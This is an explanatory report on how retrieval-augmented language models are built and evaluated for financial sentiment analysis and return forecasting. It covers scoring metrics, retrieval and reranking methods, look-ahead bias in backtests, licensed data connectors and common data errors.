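# Retrieval-augmented language models in financial forecasting and sentiment analysis: how accurate and reliable are they?

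## What are these systems, and how is their accuracy measured?

A retrieval-augmented language model is an AI system that searches outside documents or data before it answers a question. Banks, investment funds and individual traders use these systems to judge whether a piece of news is good or bad for a company, and to forecast share returns, company earnings or the outcome of takeovers. The systems search sources such as news stories, company filings and licensed market data. Their accuracy depends a good deal on the task and the measure used, since a system can judge a news story correctly and still lose money trading on it.

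### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Enhancing Financial Sentiment Analysis via Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training procedure, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really comes next receives a higher probability. Developers first do this on very large collections of text, then train the model further to act as an assistant. Anthropic (2026) outlines these two stages for its Claude models. To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. When it writes about a company without looking anything up, it relies on patterns stored in its parameters during training.

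Those patterns stop at the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. According to the *Claude Fable 5.1* page, Anthropic released that model on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff in June, so its stored information was already about two months old at release. Better reasoning does not close this gap, because a model's parameters do not change when a company publishes new results. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that the company's models may lack accurate information about anything after the cutoff. A model without a search tool may decline to answer questions about later events, or it may produce a fluent but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

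The remedy is to supply the missing facts as text. For example, Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 include a notice about events of June 2026, with the remark that Claude knows of them "only from this notice" (Willison, 2026). Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this by searching outside documents or data for material relevant to a question and giving that material to a language model along with the question. This model, called the reader, then writes the label or forecast.

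Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They distinguished the knowledge in a model's parameters, which its developers cannot easily revise, from the knowledge in a searchable index, which anyone can inspect and replace. Their index held Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. A financial system's index holds news, filings and prices instead. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that retrieval requires extra storage, and extra computing for each answer. It also does not guarantee that the search finds the right passage or that the language model uses it properly.

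### Labelling, forecasting and trading

Financial sentiment analysis means labelling the tone of a text as positive, negative or neutral for a company or asset. A program's label counts as correct if it matches the one a human annotator would give. Annotators can label the text before the program runs, and their labels are not necessarily connected to what the share price does next.

A forecast concerns something that has not yet happened or that nobody can yet observe. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the forecast of an event as P(Z = 1 | I<sub>t</sub>), the probability that the event Z occurs given only the information I available before the moment of decision t. A proper forecasting question also sets a date and a rule for settling it. For example, "Will Alphabet report third-quarter revenue above $127.97 billion?"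 is a proper question if asked before the announcement, but "Is Alphabet doing well?" is not, because it sets neither a date nor a rule.

A trading decision also depends on the price at which one can actually buy or sell, the cost of trading, how much capital to risk and when to exit. A trader who acts on a correct forecast that a share will rise 0.1% tomorrow can still lose money if buying and selling the share costs 0.2%.

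A correct sentiment label can be a poor forecast, as results from Alphabet, Google's parent company, showed on 28 October 2026. Its quarterly revenue had grown 25% in a year, to $127.58 billion, but analysts had expected about 0.3% more, $127.97 billion. The shares fell about 9%, to $295.20, within an hour of the market's close, according to *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (ABC News, 2026). An annotator who saw only a headline about 25% growth would label it positive, and a program that did the same would be marked correct. A forecaster who used that label to predict the next hour's return would have been badly wrong. A trader who read the news late would have needed to predict whether the price would fall further from $295.20. It fell to $289.95, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours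 trading* (Huamani, 2026).

Besides the revenue shortfall, net income fell from $34.98 billion to $26.17 billion, and earnings were $2.12 a share against estimates of around $3.01. A loss on equity investments accounted for 55 cents of that gap, but adding it back gives only $2.67. The Indian telecom company Bharti Airtel is a clearer example of good news that falls short of expectations. Morningstar's *Bharti Airtel's Quarterly Profit Rises, Misses Estimate* (2026) reports that profit rose 31%, from 67.92 billion to 88.875 billion rupees, but was almost 5% below the analysts' estimate of 93.28 billion. An annotator could defensibly label this "positive" compared with the earlier profit or "negative" compared with the estimate, so the annotation instructions have to specify which comparison to use.

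These uses are high-stakes largely because such moves happen so quickly. An investor with $1 million in Alphabet shares lost about $90,000 within the hour, before regular trading had reopened. One who had borrowed four dollars for every dollar of their own would have lost about 45% of their own money. When a fund makes the mistake, its clients bear most of the loss. When a bank trading on its own account makes it, the shareholders bear the loss, and retail traders bear their own. Because the program owns nothing and cannot compensate anyone, accountability has to rest with people and firms. How it is divided among the trader, the employer, the software vendor and the data supplier depends on their contracts and the law.

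### Scoring labels

Accuracy is the share of cases that a program gets right. It is misleading when one class is much more common than the others, as neutral items often are in financial news. For example, if a set of 300 news items has 200 neutral, 50 positive and 50 negative, a program that labels every item neutral has an accuracy of 66.7%, even though it identifies none of the positive or negative items.

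Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of items given the label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of items in the class that receive the label. The always-neutral program has a precision of 0.667 and a recall of 1 on neutral items, so its F1 for that class is 0.80. Its F1 is 0 on the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.80 / 3 = 0.27.

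A second program might correctly label 120 of the neutral items and 40 in each of the smaller classes, positive and negative. It would label 40 neutral items positive and another 40 negative, and it would label the remaining 10 positive and 10 negative items neutral.

| Program | Neutral F1 | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "neutral" | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 0.27 |
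| Tries to separate the classes | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.65 |

Accuracy does not distinguish between these programs. The choice of measure also affects how much a technical failure lowers a model's score. Zhang and colleagues label free-text answers by searching them for the words "negative", "neutral" and "positive", and they count an answer with none of these words as neutral. This convention is reasonable, but on a test set like the one above, a model that produced only gibberish would have an accuracy of 66.7%.

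### Scoring forecasts

The simplest score for a forecast of a quantity, such as earnings per share, is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasts of an event's probability are commonly scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a takeover will close, and it closes. That forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The system also gives a 70% chance that a company will beat its earnings estimate, and the company misses. That forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the system's Brier score is the average, 0.265. Answering 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

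Xu and colleagues classify the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, a type of rule that discourages unjustified confidence. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25. The rule therefore favours calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Beating the 0.25 scored by a forecaster who always answers 50% is a low bar. If nine in ten announced takeovers go through, a forecaster who answers 90% every time without reading anything will score 0.09. A system has to score lower than that to show that its reading helped.

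Investors choosing among many stocks often care more about how the stocks' returns rank than about the exact return of each. Rank correlation (RankIC) compares a model's ranking of stocks with the ranking of their later returns. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, 0 means the model has no skill, and −1 means its ranking is exactly reversed. The table shows a worked example for five stocks.

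| Stock | Model's rank | Later return | Rank by return | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | +3% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −2% | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | +2% | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | −1% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. The formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3 for n = 5. Five stocks can be ordered in 120 ways, and 41 of those orders would score 0.3 or more, so a random ordering would do at least this well about a third of the time.

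A far smaller figure can be valuable with hundreds of stocks. A true rank correlation of 0.05 is nearly useless for any one pair of stocks. If returns follow roughly a bell curve, the stock that the model ranks higher will beat the other about 52 times in 100. But over many such bets, the random gains and losses partly cancel, so expected profit grows with the number of bets while the random swing grows only with its square root. On one bet, the expected profit is about 0.05 times the typical swing. Over 400 independent bets, it is about 0.05 × √400 = 1 times the typical swing of the whole portfolio.

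That calculation depends heavily on the bets being independent. Bank shares tend to fall together, as do shares in chip makers, and if 400 stocks behave like 25 separate bets, the ratio drops to 0.25. However many stocks the system covers, a customer who asks about one of them still gets a forecast that is right 52 times in 100.

### Scoring investments

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average return minus what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of the returns (their typical distance from the average). A strategy that earned 10% a year while cash earned 4%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Over a single year, luck alone commonly shifts the measured ratio by about 1 in either direction, so a strategy with no merit can easily show 0.5. After four years, the typical error is still around 0.5.

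A high return may also come only from a rising market. For a single stock, analysts therefore look at the abnormal or residual return, the part that the wider market's movement does not explain. If a stock that normally moves in step with the market falls 9% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −7%.

The same reasoning applied to a whole strategy gives alpha, the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. Suppose a fund returned 14% in a year when cash earned 4% and the market 12%, and its holdings tend to move 1.1% for every 1% move in the market. Market exposure alone would have earned 4 + 1.1 × (12 − 4) = 12.8%, which leaves 1.2 percentage points. If a preference for small companies explains another 0.7 points, alpha is 0.5 points. If the 14% was measured before trading costs of 1 point, alpha after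 costs is −0.5 points.

### Testing on the past

Most tests of these systems use past returns because waiting for new ones would take years. In such a test, called a backtest, the tester picks a past date, gives the forecasting or trading method only the information that was public by then, and compares its answers with what followed.

Look-ahead bias occurs when information that did not exist at the time of the supposed forecast inflates test results. In a retrieval-augmented system, this information can come from documents written after the forecast date, which Xu and colleagues treat as feature leakage, or from training data that already contain the outcome, which they call parametric leakage.

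## How does the system find evidence and turn it into a forecast?

*Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how a share will perform against the market over the next one, three and five trading days. Its example is a story that the news service Benzinga ran on 30 April 2020, headlined "Apple Reports Big Q2 Earnings Beat, Driven By Record Services Revenue". For each story, the system fixes a decision time, discards everything published later, scores the remaining passages and gives the five highest-scoring to the reader model, which writes the forecast.

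### Fixing the time and the query

A program first turns the story into a record containing the company's ticker symbol, the time of the event and the text of the query. It also assigns the story a type by counting keywords. The Apple story contains "earnings", "beat" and "revenue", so the program files it under earnings and guidance. This method is easy to check but crude. For example, the invented headline "Company cuts profit forecast after antitrust fine" contains two earnings keywords and two legal ones, so the program would treat it as a tie and file it under "Other/Mixed".

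When a story appears during trading hours, the system makes its forecast after that day's close, and a trader can act on it the next day. The system holds stories from evenings, weekends and holidays until the next trading session. In the Apple example, it uses prices up to the close on 30 April for a trade on 1 May. This rule avoids having to reconstruct what the market knew minute by minute, but the trader misses the first reaction to daytime news, which can be large, as when Alphabet fell 9% within an hour.

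### Removing what came later

The system searches news stories and company filings from EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It dates each filing by the moment EDGAR accepted it, because a calendar date doesn't show whether a filing came out before or after a decision on the same day. The system deletes anything later than the decision time, along with the triggering story and any copies it can identify by web address, title or similar text.

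Up to 20 candidate passages remain for each story. At most 20% can concern other companies in the same sector, and the rest concern the same company as the story. A rival's results can be informative, but without this cap, general sector news could crowd out news about the company. The rule still misses some relevant firms, such as an important supplier in a different sector. The step also depends on correct timestamps, because a story wrongly dated too early passes through the filter.

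### Matching words and matching meaning

The system scores each candidate in two ways. BM25, a long-established formula, looks for words that the passage shares with the query. As *AB-RAG* (2026) explains, rare words count for more than common ones, and the formula corrects for the length of the passage. Each shared word adds this amount to the score:

weight × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

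The weight is higher for rarer words, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, use the standard settings, k = 1.2 and b = 0.75. With these settings, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds exactly its weight to the score, a word that occurs twice adds 1.375 times its weight, and a word that occurs ten times adds only 1.96 times its weight. BM25 is good at finding exact names and terms, but it adds nothing to the score for "net sales" when the query has "revenue".

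An embedding model can make that connection. It turns each text into a long list of numbers (3,072 in the model that Akarsu and colleagues used), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. But Apple's results for 2019 and 2020 also get similar lists, because they have nearly the same meaning apart from the dates and figures that matter for a forecast.

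Tests have given conflicting results on whether BM25 or embeddings are better at finding the right financial document. Akarsu and colleagues ran 23,088 questions against 7,318 documents that mix text and tables. BM25 placed the right document among the top five for 64.4% of questions, and embeddings did so for 58.7%. In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) found the opposite with 150 questions about long company filings. Embeddings found the right filing for 88% of questions, and BM25 did so for 32%.

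The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. In the first test, a language model had rewritten the questions to include details such as the company's name and the year of the report, which helps word matching. The questions in the second test used analysts' shorthand, such as "net AR" for the balance sheet item "Trade receivables, net".

After finding the right filing, the system must also find the right pages within it. In the second test, embeddings retrieved on average 34% of the pages that contained the answer. Tables are a common cause of failure, because "net income" and "2019" may sit in separate cells and the embedding does not connect them. In a sample of 100 misses from the first test, a language model attributed 73 to this kind of problem.

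### Combining the scores

BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so Zhao and Welsch rescale both before averaging them with equal weights. Within each story's set of candidates, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The table applies this to three invented passages for the Apple story.

| Passage | BM25 | Rescaled | Cosine | Rescaled | Average |
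|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: another outlet's rewording of the earnings story | 14 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B: a filing passage warning of weak demand next quarter | 6 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C: a calendar of companies reporting Q2 earnings | 16 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If the prompt had room for two passages, the reader would receive A and C but not B, the only passage with new information about Apple's prospects.

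The example also shows why the date filter has to come before the scoring. Suppose a fourth passage, D, appeared a day after the decision and has a BM25 score of 36 and a cosine similarity of 0.70. If the program scores all four passages before deleting D, the BM25 scale runs from 6 to 36 instead of from 6 to 16. A's average drops to 0.63 and C's to 0.17, while B's stays at 0.30 and overtakes C's. D never reaches the reader, but it has still changed the evidence the reader receives. Zhao and Welsch avoid this by filtering first.

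*TIEM* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that searches for earlier events in the opposite order. It first ranks a general pool of facts by meaning and keeps a shortlist, then removes facts about other companies or from later dates. No later facts from this search reach the prompt, but they can take up places on the shortlist and leave fewer usable facts.

A common alternative to rescaling is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in the two rankings. The program typically calculates 1 / (60 + rank) for a passage in each ranking and adds the two results. This gives the same order for the three passages above (A, C, B).

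Combining the two methods usually helps, but not always. In tests by Akarsu and colleagues, rank fusion raised the share of questions with the right document in the top five to 69.5%, and an equal-weight average of the scores raised it to 72.6%. *Query Generation Pipeline with Enhanced Answerability Assessment for Financial Information Retrieval* (2025) also reports that a combination worked best on banking documents, where word matching alone did poorly. But when Kobeissi and Langlais fused their strong embedding results with their weak BM25 results, the share of questions with the right filing fell from 88% to 61%. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable starting point, but a firm should test them on its own documents.

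### Reranking the shortlist

Many systems then rerank the best candidates with a cross-encoder, a slower model that processes the query and a passage together instead of comparing a separate list of numbers for each. Akarsu and colleagues reranked 50 candidates per question, which raised their system's success rate from 69.5% to 81.6%, the largest gain from any single step they tested.

With only 20 candidates, however, the rate fell to 45.8%, well below the result without reranking. Their own figures show that the top 20 contained the right document for 87.7% of questions, so missing documents, the cause they suggest, can hardly be the main reason. When Kobeissi and Langlais also reranked 20 candidates, the share of relevant pages they retrieved rose from 34% to 41%.

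Zhao and Welsch adjust each passage's score by at most 0.06 instead of using a cross-encoder. The adjustment depends on how well forecasts that cited news or filings turned out in similar past cases, and it is too small to lift passage B above passage C in the example.

### Filling the prompt and reading the answer

The five best passages go into the prompt, each with an identifier. Zhao and Welsch print three of those chosen for the Apple story:

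- a news item reporting that Apple would give no guidance for the following quarter
- the filing in which Apple announced its results
- the attached press release, with figures for revenue, earnings, dividends and share buybacks.

The program adds a short summary of recent prices. For Apple, the summary included the stock's gains of 2.10% in a day and 6.82% in five days, and the fact that it had done better than QQQ, the fund this system uses to represent the market.

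The instructions tell the reader to use only this material and answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can process. For each of the three periods, the answer contains a label of +1, 0 or −1, the identifiers of the passages the reader relied on and a reason. It also includes the main uncertainty. A label of +1 counts as correct only if the share's abnormal return is more than one standard deviation above zero, which might be three percentage points over three days.

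A fixed format makes the answers easy to score, but it can hide important differences. The prompt defines 0 as "neutral/uncertain", so a confident forecast of no effect and an admission that the evidence is unclear both get a 0. Zhao and Welsch report that around 88% of citations are valid, meaning that the cited passage was in the prompt. A program can check this automatically, but a valid citation is only weak evidence that the passage supports the reason given.

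### Why a relevant passage can be useless

The Apple prompt shows that retrieved passages can repeat the headline and leave out useful details. The filing repeats the news that Apple has reported its results. None of the three printed passages gives the analysts' estimates, so the reader can't tell by how much Apple beat expectations. The most useful item is probably the news that Apple would give no guidance.

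All the scores described so far measure relevance, or how well a passage matches the query. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines the usefulness (utility) of a passage d as the difference it makes to the reader's accuracy:

utility of d = accuracy with d − accuracy without any passage

Suppose a reader gets 50 of 100 forecasts right with no passages and 53 right with one passage for each. The average utility of those passages is 0.03. A near-duplicate of the triggering story gets a high relevance score but adds nothing, because it only repeats the story. The formula does not fully capture this redundancy, because it compares each passage with an empty prompt. Two copies of a useful report would both get a high value, although the second adds nothing once the first is in the prompt. Choosing a fifth passage therefore requires measuring what it adds to the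 other four.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, measured this effect with 1,900 questions about fictional events, which no model could have memorised. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 72.6% correctly when given one relevant document. Its accuracy was 72.1% with five copies of that document and 71.6% with five paraphrases, but 87.8% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. Forecasting is harder than answering simple factual questions like these, but the result suggests that filling a prompt with versions of one story wastes most of the space.

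Much financial news is repetitive. Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, studied 17 million articles published on Bloomberg's terminals between 2000 and 2014. In 48% of them, at least 80% of the distinct words had already appeared in similar recent stories about the same company. For example, two articles were headlined "Apple Said Developing Curved iPhone Screens" and "Apple developing larger, curved-screen iPhones". A program that looks for identical titles would miss this pair, but one that compares full texts would catch it, because the two texts share about 90% of their words.

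Articles that combine facts from several earlier stories are harder to detect as old news, because no single earlier story matches them closely. People have trouble with them too. Fedyk and Hodson asked 41 finance professionals to rate the novelty of headlines from 1 to 7, and they gave recombined old news an average of 3.03 and plain reprints 2.61. In Zhao and Welsch's system, less than 1% of the selected evidence nearly duplicated the triggering story, but this figure does not cover passages that repeat one another.

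One way to keep repetitive news from crowding out other evidence is to reserve part of the prompt for each kind. Liu and colleagues give separate shares to the current event, the company's earlier events, longer episodes, themes that span several companies, and lessons from past forecasts. However, cutting each kind to a fixed length may remove an important sentence.

It may also help to tell the reader that a story is old instead of just deleting the copies. Tetlock (2011) found in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* that share prices react less to stale news, and that the reaction tends to reverse over the following week. Knowing that the market is reacting to a repeated story could therefore inform a forecast over five trading days.

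### Agents that choose their own searches

The fixed pipeline searches only once, so it cannot go back for the missing analysts' estimates. An agent can search again because it is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the model writes down what information is missing, issues a query, receives passages and repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough. For the Apple story, an agent might look up the estimates, search for comments about the next quarter, and then calculate how often the shares rose after earlier good results.

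An agent's tools determine what it can do. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), one tool searches for articles, another returns an article's full text, and a third runs code for calculations. *FrontierFinance* (2026) includes tools made for finance. Some give access to EDGAR filings, market prices and web search, two handle long web pages, and one is a calculator.

This freedom creates new ways to fail. A poor first query can send the whole search in the wrong direction. *SearchSkill* (2026) points out that redundant queries use up a limited search budget. For example, an agent might search three times for Apple's earnings beat and find three versions of the same story. The agent also has to know when to stop. The agent in *Hindcast* (2026) stops when its estimated confidence is high enough, when new queries turn up little new information, or when it reaches a limit, which is three rounds by default.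 An overconfident model will stop too early under the confidence rule.

Some agents keep notes from one forecast to the next, which lets them update an earlier view but can also preserve a mistake. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* that when a system answers questions about company accounts, a wrong figure in its memory can lead to errors in later answers.

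Repeated searches also make it harder to exclude information from after the decision, since each one may retrieve some. *TimeSeek* (2026) relies on a web search with a date filter. *Hindcast* uses a stored archive and enforces the cutoff in software that the agent cannot change.

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, avoid the problem by forecasting in real time. Every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, they gave a commercial AI model the same prompt about each company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. The model wrote its own queries, browsed news sites and the social network X, and returned 40 values, including ratings of the share from −5 to +5. They collected the answers between one day's close and the next day's opening, so the outcomes did not yet exist. Nobody can repeat the test, because the web has changed and they always used the newest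 version of the model. With the fixed pipeline, an engineer can inspect the 20 candidates behind a failed forecast, change one step and run it again, which is not possible with a live search.

### Retrieving past prices instead of text

A system can also retrieve past price movements. In *Enhancing Financial Time-Series Forecasting with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built FinSeer, a retriever for a small language model that forecasts whether a share will rise or fall the next day. One query consists of the ticker MO, the date 2 June 2015 and the last five closing prices (29.669, 29.9872, 29.8657, 29.6227 and 29.6227). FinSeer searches earlier sequences of prices and of technical indicators, which traders calculate from prices. The pool of sequences it can search grows by one day each time the query date moves forward.

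Retrievers trained on text do badly at finding sequences that help with a forecast, because they mostly pick other sequences of closing prices that look similar on the surface. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a retriever, FinSeer, to pick sequences that help the language model answer correctly. They gave the model a query with one candidate sequence at a time and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer. FinSeer learned to prefer the candidates that led to the highest probabilities. However, share prices are very noisy, so a sequence may have pointed to the right answer by luck.

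This design also leaves out the news. Apple's shares rose 6.82% in the five days before its report, but those prices would have been the same whether or not the company was about to withhold its guidance.

The test has two weaknesses. It leaves out days when a share moved only slightly (between −0.5% and +0.55%), although a trader cannot know in advance which days those will be. The training and test data also cover different companies over the same dates. Xiao and colleagues chose this split to prevent leakage, but shares tend to move together, so a model trained on how some companies' shares moved on a given day has indirect information about the others.

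## Where do the financial data come from, and what can be wrong with them?

Systems that forecast share returns usually combine free company filings with paid data. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 45,964 quarterly reports, which anyone can download from EDGAR, but it also required three licensed databases: Compustat for standardised accounts, I/B/E/S for analysts' forecasts and CRSP for daily share returns.

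| Data | Example | Who controls them | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | EDGAR | Companies write them and the SEC publishes them | Public and free |
| News | Reuters News, MT Newswires | News agencies and data vendors | Mostly licensed |
| Share prices | CRSP | Exchanges and data vendors | Licensed, although many websites show recent prices free |
| Standardised accounts | Compustat | S&P Global | Licensed |
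| Analysts' forecasts | I/B/E/S | London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) | Licensed |
| Broker research | A bank's report on a company | The bank or broker | Clients and paying subscribers |
| Social media | X | The platform | Often free to read, but the platform sets terms for bulk collection |

With standardised accounts, a model does not have to search filings for figures, but someone has to decide how each company's items fit the common categories. For example, one retailer may include delivery costs in its cost of sales while another reports them separately.

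### How models reach licensed data

Vendors now connect their data to language models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. With a common standard, engineers build one connection for each application and each database, so linking five AI applications to eight databases takes 13 connections instead of 40.

The vendor runs a server that offers the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The server checks that the customer has a licence for the data and returns the result, which is added to the prompt. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) describes the three calls that answer a typical question, such as how much amortisation of intangible assets the medical device maker Stryker reported within operating expenses for 2020. The first call turns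 the company's name into an identifier, the second finds the right series of figures, and the third returns the value for the chosen year, $472 million. This method doesn't involve ranking passages, but if the model uses the wrong identifier or year, it gets a precise figure that doesn't answer the question.

LSEG announced its server in October 2025. LSEG's page *Trusted Financial Data for AI* lists accounts, analysts' estimates and Reuters News as available, and historical share prices and earnings-call transcripts as planned. However, LSEG also offers tools for equities and historical time series to Claude users, so a firm planning a backtest should check what data its own connection returns.

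FactSet launched a server with nine datasets in December 2025, after a trial with 45 firms and more than 800 users (FactSet, 2025). S&P Global supplies data through the *LLM-ready API* from Kensho, its AI subsidiary. The API doesn't use AI to retrieve the data. Kensho advertises "Same question, same answer, every time", but the answer could still change if a company restates its accounts.

Bloomberg (2026) followed on 29 September with its Enterprise MCP server. The server covers more than 100 million securities and over 50,000 data fields and limits how much data one call can fetch, according to *Bloomberg launches Enterprise MCP for AI data access* (Lagonsin, 2026).

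According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), the company instead keeps copies of data from Daloopa, PitchBook, Crunchbase and LSEG News on its own infrastructure, partly because MCP connectors can be hard to use effectively. The copies let OpenAI improve the search and trace a figure to a particular table or passage. But when a vendor corrects an error, users see the correction only after OpenAI updates its copy. Banks can also connect their existing subscriptions, such as those to Bloomberg or FactSet, according to Fortune's *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (2026).

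### Licences and liability

A connector does not usually give the customer new rights to data. LSEG's users need an existing subscription as well as credentials for the server, and a subscription may cover less than they expect. Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) built their own server for LSEG data. Their paper, *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, notes that the standard licence for Workspace, LSEG's main product, excludes the service for retrieving the text of company filings, even though EDGAR publishes those filings free.

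Licences also restrict reuse. S&P Global makes its data available in ChatGPT, but not for training. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests trading agents and includes the software and frozen price data but not the licensed headlines, so researchers need a subscription to run new agents on the same news. *Data vendors are vagueposting about MCP prices* (Raman Jones, 2026) reports that exchanges and vendors charge for AI access without disclosing how much, which makes costs hard to compare.

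AI companies take little responsibility for what a connector returns. Anthropic lists FactSet's connector in its directory (*FactSet AI-Ready Data*) but warns there that it "cannot verify" that outside developers' tools "will work as intended". LSEG, Kensho and OpenAI advertise traceable sources on their product pages but do not say there who bears the loss if a figure is wrong. That depends on each customer's contract, and regulators have their own rules for firms that rely on outside suppliers. Kensho links answers to the original filing where it can, which at least lets users check a figure before acting on it.

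### How often models fetch the wrong figure

Kim and Huang, who work for the data vendor Daloopa, tested four models from late 2025 on 500 questions, each about a single financial figure. With Daloopa's tools, the models answered between 80% and 91% correctly, depending on the model and its settings. With web search alone, three of them answered between 20% and 71% correctly. The lowest result exaggerates the value of vendor data, because that model's search tool returned only short extracts from web pages, and the model left 55% of the questions unanswered.

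The most accurate set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, got 46 questions wrong, and 29 of these errors involved the wrong period. For example, Daloopa labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 "2022FY", but the tool's description did not explain this convention, and the model requested "2023FY" and received figures for a different year. For companies outside the US, accuracy was 95.8% when the financial year ended in December, but the model answered only 11 of 17 questions correctly when the year ended in March, as is common in Japan.

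Period errors can also let future information into a backtest. One question was about the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave on 11 March 2021 for its next quarter. The answer was $56.5 million, but models often returned $60 million, a figure from a later earnings call. This happened because Daloopa files forecasts under the period in which a company announces them. A system tested on its forecasts as of March 2021 would then have received information that did not yet exist.

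Mansouri and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on LSEG data. It answered 69.7% of 990 financial questions correctly. It did best on multi-step calculations for which it had found relevant data, scoring 80.4%. It scored 50% on other kinds of questions, many of which depended on the text of filings. Part of the difficulty was that a question written for a single report may omit the year, which a database query needs.

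Neither test measures how often the vendors' own figures are wrong. Kim and Huang drew their questions from Daloopa's database and checked the answers against source documents. They first excluded calculated figures and figures that a program had tagged without human checks, which together made up about 9% of the database. They note that the automatically tagged figures have higher error rates but do not say how high. A customer's query might still retrieve those figures.

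### Dates, names and tickers

A filing's acceptance time also determines which day's return a test should compare it with. Suppose EDGAR accepts a quarterly report at 16:30 on a Thursday, half an hour after the market closes, and dates it Thursday. A test that uses only the date will compare the report with Thursday's return, which was already fixed when the report came out. Wang and colleagues avoid this by matching a filing with the same day's return only if EDGAR accepted it before the close on a trading day. Otherwise, or if the acceptance time is missing, they use the next trading day's return. This prevents look-ahead bias, but if a report came out at 8:00 and its acceptance time is missing, the test misses the market's first reaction.

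News timestamps can be wrong, which can make a worthless trading rule look profitable. Wang treats a story that has a date but no time as if it had appeared at the end of that day. If the time has no time zone, he assumes New York time. A story stamped in Coordinated Universal Time will then reach the model a few hours late, which is a safe error. But a story stamped in California time would reach the model three hours before it was published.

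Data can also be matched to the wrong security because of similar names or reused tickers. In early 2020, some investors who wanted shares in Zoom Video Communications (ticker ZM) bought Zoom Technologies (ticker ZOOM), an unrelated company. The SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies that March. A program that matches news to companies by name can make the same mistake. Tickers are also sometimes reassigned. META belonged to an investment fund in 2021 and has belonged to Facebook's parent company since June 2022, so a search for META's 2021 prices might return the fund's.

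Bloomberg's server has tools that match a name, ticker or description to the right security, but the numbers also need labels. Lagonsin reports that Tony McManus, who runs Bloomberg's enterprise data business, says an agent cannot tell from a last price alone which currency it is in or what kind of price it is.

### Figures that change afterwards

Companies sometimes correct their accounts, and many databases keep only the latest figure. Suppose a company reports earnings of $1.00 a share in February, then discovers an accounting error and restates them as $0.80 in August. A backtest using such a database would give the model the $0.80 figure for a forecast dated April. The model might then correctly predict a fall in the share price because its input included a correction that was not published until four months later.

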